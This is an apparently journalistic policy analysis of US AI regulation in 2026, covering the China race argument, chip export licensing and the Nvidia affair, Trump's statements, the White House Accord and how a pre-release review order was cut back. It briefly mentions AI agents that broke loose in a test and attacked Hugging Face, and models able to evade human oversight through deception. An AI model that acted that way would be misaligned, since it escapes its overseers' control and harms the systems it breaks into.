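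A short lead would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If progress became ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues calculate it could, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. But developers are also most likely to lose control of AI in that scenario. It is hard to believe both that AI will be powerful enough to decide which country dominates the world and that its danger is "a hoax", as Trump told Huang in September. If Narayanan and Kapoor are instead right that AI spreads slowly, a lead of a few months matters little, because the advantage will go to whichever country uses AI best.

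Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, say that the United States is ahead of China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The estimate covers only released models.

Reporting test results and accidents should cost almost no time, since staff can write the reports while training continues. An audit costs time only if the release, or the next training run, has to wait for it. Suppose that Congress made the voluntary 30-day review mandatory and that a model could not be released until the review was over:

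- If the developer works on its next model in the meantime, every release comes a month late. A seven-month lead shrinks to six months and stays there.
- If the developer must stop all training during each review and releases four models a year, it loses four months every year. The lead is gone in less than two years.

The China argument is therefore weak against reporting and auditing, and fairly strong against a unilateral halt or limit on the pace of development. A rule that made developers guard their models better could even protect the lead, since a stolen model closes the gap immediately. The Treasury has already sanctioned Chinese AI startups over alleged theft of trade secrets, an allegation Beijing calls baseless, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

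Trump also claims that China has no guardrails, which is false. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Shanghai and Beijing were still announcing newly registered services in 2026, according to headlines listed beside Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Xiao adds that China has separate rules for humanlike AI and for agents. When Ross Douthat, the *60 Minutes* interviewer, suggested that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever Xi says is law there, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

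But the registration rule is largely about controlling what chatbots tell the public. It shows that a country can regulate its AI companies and remain competitive, but not that China would slow down because a model was becoming dangerous.

### Pacing together

Amodei's proposal for agreements with authoritarian governments is meant to avoid choosing between a unilateral slowdown and an unrestricted race. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides can show restraint if the game repeats, and each new generation of models gives a country the chance to respond to cheating by racing again. This works only if each side can detect cheating before it produces a decisive lead. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Better training methods leave no such trace, and a small team could keep them secret.

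Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the US and China would establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

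Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. No public account of that meeting seems to have appeared by 4 December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This shared intention does little to raise *p*, because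 neither side can check whether the other is acting on it.

Trump has been inconsistent about whether to work with China on AI rules. On 29 September he said that he did not want to govern AI together with Xi. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But after the summit he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. If he meant it, he no longer assumes that China will refuse all restraint.

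### Selling chips to the rival

If the leading AI power will dominate the world, a government should be very reluctant to sell its rival the chips used to train AI models. Federal policy in the year beginning December 2025 does not fit that reasoning well.

In late 2025 Congress was considering the Gain AI Act, which would have let American buyers order advanced chips before Chinese buyers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got the act removed from the annual defense bill. That December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. In return the government would take 25% of the revenue, according to The Business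 Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Of these, Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

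Huang makes a strategic case for the sales, arguing that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Chinese companies have so far ordered few H200s while China builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". The low orders suggest that Beijing does not want to depend on Nvidia, which weakens Huang's argument. An official who thinks the United States can safely license the sale of 880,000 chips to China will also find it hard to claim that a 30-day review would let China take the lead.

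This inconsistency suggests that the administration gives the race with China less weight when a large American company stands to earn money there. It does not refute the China argument, which can be sound even if its supporters are inconsistent.

Illegal sales are a separate problem. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, and that some were at military research organizations. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China.

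Huang admitted the affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, after the Times reported an alleged second affair, with an Nvidia executive. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed itself by 23 November after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. On 1 December Huang testified behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them and that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy. But he accepted that some chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat.

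By then the administration had begun tightening its policy. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November requires licenses for certain chip shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A week later the department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to buy American technology.

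### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that an effort to put three chip measures into the yearly defense bill, the NDAA for fiscal 2027, was under way by July, when Beijing denounced it. The affair gave the effort momentum. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent the measures needed, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland. Shortly afterwards he opened a televised hearing with Huang. Both houses, which have passed the defense bill every year for half a century, still had to pass this one, and Trump had to sign it.

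| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Extend limits on chipmaking equipment to foreign suppliers, after a period of negotiation with allies; require US permission to service restricted machines |

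The Overwatch Act has changed since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. As introduced, it gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a November version as permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. A ban that starts at Blackwell would not cover the H200, the chip at the center of the dispute, and would mostly write into law a limit that Trump already says he supports. But it would stop a president from waiving that limit as part of a trade deal.

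The tracking requirement may be useful beyond export control, because an agreement to pace AI development would also require knowing where large numbers of chips are. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its own location software.

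The China argument has helped produce the AI legislation closest to passing, but it has also held back rules on American developers. It is politically easier for Congress to restrict sales to a foreign rival than to regulate American developers, though Nvidia's success in 2025 shows that even restricting sales was difficult before the scandal. Lawmakers have also tried to use the yearly defense bill to override state AI laws.

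Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to replace Johnson as speaker in January 2027, called in September for Congress to act immediately to slow AI down. Senate Democrats promise to investigate the chip approvals and Trump's intervention at Nvidia. Trump has said he would accept new rules only if they do not put the United States far behind China. A bill limited to reporting and audits could meet that condition while reducing the US lead by about a month or less, but a bill that limited the pace of AI development only for American companies probably could not.

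## The president's position and the divisions within his administration

Even a bill limited to reporting and audits would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his record makes it hard to predict whether he would sign. His administration has warned in official documents that frontier models may threaten national security, but Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. His officials also disagree with one another, though rarely in public.

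### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden wrote that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Most of the order instructed federal agencies, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as applying primarily to government. The main exception was the duty to report. As well as test results, a developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department how it was protecting the training run from intruders and guarding the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

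The order also covered loss of control. Its definition of the models it applied to included those capable of "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. But a company could release any model, however badly the tests went, as long as it reported the results.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, along with other Biden orders, on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed his own order, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). He also told officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring developers to report quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office, so the reporting duty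 ended with Biden's order.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, the regulatory capture argument that Sacks later used against Anthropic. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

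In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI, complaining that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. The office kept testing models but focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control was unlikely to qualify in 2025, because nobody could demonstrate it.

The administration's most careful statement on frontier risk is in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, although the plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race" (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). The plan warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks" in cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks. It also acknowledged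 that the inner workings of these systems are "poorly understood" and called for research into interpreting and controlling them.

These passages read much like researchers' warnings, but the remedies in the plan were research and voluntary testing. The administration rarely draws attention to the passages. In June 2026 a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summarized the Action Plan as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations" and left out the warnings.

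### What changed after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared testing new models to approving new drugs.

Hassett's comparison implied a bigger change than anything in Biden's order. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective. Under a similar requirement for AI, uncertainty about a model would be a reason to hold it back, whereas uncertainty is usually used as an argument against regulation. Such a requirement would also need an act of Congress.

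The administration signaled an interest in negotiating AI guardrails with China during Trump's visit to Beijing that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026). In June Trump signed the order that set up the 30-day review. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but the review was voluntary and much weaker than the approval process for drugs.

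Mythos probably moved these officials because it raised a problem that fell within their own jobs. A Treasury secretary has to worry about a bank losing its records but has no obvious duty to prevent human extinction. Powell could also rely on an existing system of supervision that requires banks to heed the Federal Reserve. The concern that spread in the spring was therefore mainly about hacking, and an official could take it very seriously while thinking that the larger warnings were fantasy.

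### What Trump said in September

Coxon's resignation brought reporters' questions about extinction to the president for several days, and his answers varied.

- On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. His concern was losing to China, which he put about a year behind.
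- In another exchange that week he said, "We'll always have something to stop them."
- On 13 September, at his golf course in Ireland, he said that "we could put guardrails", but that "very negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", as The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports.
- On 14 September he published six social media posts. He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. The only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post quoted by RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).
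- On 21 September he wrote that "we will be careful", and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". The conservative outlet Townhall published the post in *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026).

In his posts of 14 September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but the claim that regulation would ruin the companies contradicts Sacks, who says that the rules would protect the leading ones from competition. If Trump is right about the cost, Amodei is arguing against his own financial interest.

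The promise about the Justice Department is more substantial, but prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law. They can charge a person who uses an AI system to rob a bank, but not a developer that fails to check whether its next model could escape, because no federal law requires that check.

Trump also has a financial stake in the industry. The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show he bought millions of dollars of stock in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies with AI projects. That is a conflict of interest, though he would have political reasons to favor the industry even if he owned no stock. He calls AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history.

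By November Trump was telling *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails. He may have changed his mind, his answer may depend on how the question is phrased, or he may object less to guardrails than to laws that would bind him. The last possibility would explain why he could dismiss the danger, sign a voluntary accord and open a hotline with Beijing within a few weeks. He can use or drop the accord and the hotline as he likes, whereas a statute would still apply if he changed his mind.

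### Who wants what

The most direct account of the divisions comes from one unnamed senior industry source quoted by the Los Angeles Times in September. The source said that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, were most concerned about an unchecked intelligence explosion. "Most of the administration is accelerationist," the source added, meaning that it wants AI to advance as fast as possible. An industry source may know a lot about which officials listen to the industry, but may also want to flatter those officials.

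Public statements support only part of this account. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference on 10 September that the administration was balancing speed with keeping the technology away from adversaries. He spoke two days after Coxon's warning and on the day Trump said he had no concerns. Sanger and Volz note that he did not directly address the pace of progress or the agents that had broken loose. Either the source overstated the concern in Cairncross's office, or Cairncross chose not to voice it there.

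Bessent has done more publicly, including the meeting with the bank chiefs and the AI talks with China. But he also defends American chip policy, so he is not really an opponent of the AI race.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calls AI a national security issue and rejects a pause. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said in September, according to KUNR. The Pentagon warned earlier in 2026 of risks from Anthropic's model, but that was part of a separate dispute with the company.

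Vance's position has changed little since Paris. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. There is less public evidence of what his staff want, and they may want the same things he does.

Sacks has kept much of his access since he stopped being AI czar, and leaving may have made him freer to attack people who warn of catastrophe.

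| Official or group | What they appear to want | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury (Bessent) | Protection for the financial system; talks with China on testing; a continued American lead | Public actions, and one unnamed source |
| National Cyber Director (Cairncross) | Speed, with AI kept from adversaries; possibly more caution in private | A speech, and the same unnamed source |
| Intelligence (Clayton) | No pause; rules that grow out of dialogue with companies | Interviews |
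| National Economic Council (Hassett) | Testing before release, at least in spring 2026 | His comparison with drug approval |
| Vice president's office | Cooperation with companies instead of regulation | Vance's speeches |
| Sacks | No slowdown imposed by government | Interviews and posts |

Nobody in the table has publicly asked for federal limits on the pace of development like those Amodei proposes. The people listed disagree about whether to test models, how firmly to insist on testing, and how worried to sound. That leaves room for the administration to back a bill on testing or incident reports, but very little for it to back one that slows training.

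### How the president's view stops proposals below him

Michael Garcia was associate chief of policy at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect computer networks, until he left in June 2026. "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," he told Sanger and Volz. He said that when technology executives hear of a possible new policy, they call Trump, and the policy is then changed or dropped. He described the result as "inertia".

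A safety proposal can fail without Trump rejecting it. An official who drafts a new policy must get it past a supervisor, an agency head and the White House, all of whom know what the president has said. Suppose the official gives the draft a one-in-ten chance of approval and expects a rejection to damage their career. Submitting it is then worthwhile only if success matters more than nine times as much to the official as that damage. A phone call from a company's chief executive lowers the odds further. The official therefore doesn't submit the draft, and the president may conclude from the lack of proposals that his experts see no problem.

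Officials are supposed to follow an elected president's policy, so an agency can properly drop a plan that Trump has considered and refused. But when officials drop a plan because they expect him to refuse it, he may never learn what his own specialists would have recommended. His offhand remarks also matter more, because when he says he has no concerns, a civil servant three levels down may treat that as an instruction.

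This account comes from one former official, Garcia, who left before the attack on Hugging Face and Trump's September statements. In the remarks quoted, he does not name a policy that an executive blocked. Sanger and Volz, however, attribute a similar point to "former officials" in the plural, saying that some people in the administration want to do more about AI safety but do not want to cross Trump. Hassett's comparison with drug approval is evidence on the other side, since a senior official got ahead of the president in public. But Hassett works directly for Trump and can recover from a misjudgment more easily than someone in Garcia's old job.

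According to the industry source in the Los Angeles Times, the AI companies were concentrating in September on working with lawmakers rather than on convincing the president.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

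1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
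4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

The first layer improves on a promise to test products before sale, because it applies during training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so a check at release would have missed them. The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because an auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" can approve them even if the company intended too little. The companies also have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so their results may not be comparable. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or send them to the government.

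Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that deceives customers about its practices, which might include falsely claiming to follow the accord. A company that openly withdrew would face much less risk of such action.

The signers wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act already contains many of the same principles. The companies will therefore find it awkward to argue that internal controls and outside evaluations are an unbearable burden. They would probably still object to penalties or to a particular regulator.

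The signers promise to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development. The White House encouraged the companies to cooperate, but that does not exempt them from antitrust law.

### What happened to the promises of 2023

The Biden White House had tried something similar, securing voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. xAI signed for the first time in 2026.

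| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 in the end | 6 |
| Testing | Internal and external security tests before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts test models | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Theft of model weights | Investment in security | Not in the four layers |
| Publication | Public reports on capabilities and limits | Not in the four layers |
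| Board of directors | No role | An independent committee |
| Legal penalty | None | None |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their earlier promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

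A company with a low score may still have kept its word, since the researchers could count only what they could see, and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security. But the public has little reason to trust a promise that outsiders cannot check. The accord is even harder to check because it contains no promise to publish, so a similar study of it in 2028 might have almost nothing to score. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could help, depending on what the company lets them say in public.

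The 2023 results also show that voluntary promises can have some effect, since several leading companies did much of what they had promised without any threat of a fine. The gap between OpenAI and the average suggests that such promises fall short mainly at companies that care less about their reputation for safety, which are the ones a law would most need to cover.

### The Super Intelligence Force

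Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton chairs, on 4 October. A charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as is Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

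The Force has 120 days to send Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, though the Force can only recommend such a requirement.

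The Force held its first meeting in the week of 12 October. Clayton told CNBC that the members had agreed on "a protocol and path" for making sure companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), another conservative account. He gave no details in the remarks quoted. The Force also asked the president's science council to examine risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Loss of control falls most naturally under the third. Sacks, one of the best-known skeptics of the warnings, co-chairs that council and will help oversee the study. He may do so fairly, but people who already distrust the administration will not assume that he will.

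Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he cites how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve handle risk. The analogy is good, but it supports stronger oversight than he proposes. Banks cooperate with their supervisors partly because Congress gave the supervisors power to inspect and punish them. Clayton has no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI.

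On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the 13 October memo behind it. The task force will coordinate investigations and recommend enforcement priorities, with an emphasis on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These plans make Trump's promise that prosecutors would rein things in somewhat more concrete, but only for people who misuse AI. The memo's stated aims do not mention a model that escapes because its developer made a mistake.

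Clayton's group does not seem to have published any findings by early December, but it was only two months into a four-month assignment. Representative Trahan has criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress. That criticism will apply even if the report is good, because Trump could dissolve the Force as soon as he receives it.

The election does not change who runs the executive branch, because Trump's term lasts until January 2029. The outgoing Congress is unlikely to get much from the Force before it adjourns. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call Clayton to testify, request the charter and the report, and subpoena companies for the audits that only their boards see under the accord. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the chairs will investigate the companies' recent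 conduct. The administration can resist some demands for its own records by claiming executive privilege, and such disputes can last for years. AI companies usually cannot claim that privilege for their records.

The report could matter most in the Senate, where Democrats need at least four Republican votes to end debate. If Clayton recommends a legal duty to report incidents, Republican senators could vote for one without going further than the president. If he recommends only more dialogue, they will be able to cite the report as a reason to wait.

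## How a planned federal review of new models was cut back in 2026

The voluntary 30-day review that Trump ordered in June 2026 began as a stricter plan. The administration first floated a compulsory review of advanced models before release, then distanced itself from the idea in early May, according to *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). By 20 May the plan was a voluntary review lasting up to 90 days. Trump declined to sign it on 21 May, and on 2 June he signed an order that allowed up to 30 days.

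### The draft

White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles led the work on the planned review, and Anthropic's Mythos announcement had sped it up, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Developers would show the government their strongest models early. Agencies would use the time to look for dangerous capabilities and prepare defenses before hackers or foreign adversaries could exploit them, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report.

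The White House began briefing the industry on the evening of Tuesday 19 May. On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office on Thursday afternoon, according to Lawfare.

Some companies thought 90 days was far too long. Three unnamed people told Politico that industry officials had asked for 14 days instead (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said a long window might stop a developer from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The source also said it was unclear why the Treasury had a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws.

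OpenAI supported the order, according to an unnamed person cited in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had said publicly the week before that it wanted to work with the government on safe deployment.

### The calls to Trump

Three officials involved in drafting the order, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, briefed David Sacks on it early that week. He told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter window. On Wednesday night he began raising objections, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling the staff and "derailed it", a White House official told Cai and colleagues. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

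"I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. *Silicon override* gives the fullest account of what Sacks and others had argued, and of how officials answered:

- Reviews would slow innovation and could cost the United States the race with China. Some officials replied that without reviews, China could turn new American models against the United States.
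- Small updates to existing models would get stuck. Officials said that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait.
- A voluntary system would become compulsory in practice, with companies waiting for a green light before each release. The draft already contained a clause against compulsory licensing.
- A later administration could abuse the system. Officials pointed out that a later administration would not be bound by the order anyway.

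Sacks's concern about updates had some basis, because the draft did not exempt them. A secret threshold would have determined whether a new version of a powerful model needed review. His claim about delay is harder to assess. He also told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government. If they were, the order would have added little except a longer wait.

The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are less clear. Axios reported that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, while *Silicon override* puts their calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing. Musk wrote that he spoke with Trump only after Trump had declined to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke with Trump after that decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. If the calls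 came in the afternoon, they may have reinforced Trump's decision but could not have caused it.

Semafor's sources said the industry succeeded because it could appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. Only weeks earlier, the council's director, Kevin Hassett, had compared testing models with drug approval.

Apart from Trump's remarks, the denials and Lehane's statement, this account comes from anonymous sources. The evidence is strongest for Sacks' role, because a senior White House official and two other people described it to Politico, and he later publicly praised the shorter window. But officials he had surprised had a reason to blame him rather than the president. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation".

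Four people told Politico that the delay occurred partly because some chief executives could not attend at short notice. That may be true, but a scheduling problem would not explain why the review window then shrank by two-thirds.

### The order signed on 2 June

White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed the text again on Monday 1 June, and Trump signed it the next day as Executive Order 14409. The review is in section 3 of the text published by the White House, and it works as follows:

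1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They have 60 days.
2. The tests provide a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.
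3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early in order to strengthen their defenses.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the date when a developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many reports, including Business Standard's, wrongly say that they come before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. Counting back from public release would give the government access on 1 September, the same day as the partners.

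The May draft used the same starting point, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an early report on it, described a window of "at least 90 days before public release". In the example, the draft would have given the government access on 3 June, so the cut reduced its head start over the public from 120 days to 60. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full.

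| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Access comes before | Release to other trusted partners | Release to other trusted partners |
| Tests | Classified, cyber capabilities only | Classified, cyber capabilities only |
| Who designates a covered model | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
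| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out as a use of this section | Ruled out in the same words |
| Commerce Department's role | Consulted through the head of its standards institute | The same, but with the commerce secretary named |
| Deadline for the framework | 60 days | 60 days |

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) rightly calls the two versions "nearly identical". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says the earlier version had stricter requirements, but the leaked text shows only one, the 90-day window. The same article cites an unnamed source who said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing. They may have, but the clause was already in the draft that Trump refused to sign. The larger concession, making the review voluntary instead of compulsory,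 also came before the calls.

Sacks nevertheless called the change from 90 to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could run the government's review alongside their other release preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the 30 days were calendar days and that the review was meant only for models with a real jump in cyber capabilities. The order does not limit the review to such models, so whether it applies only to them depends on where the NSA sets the threshold.

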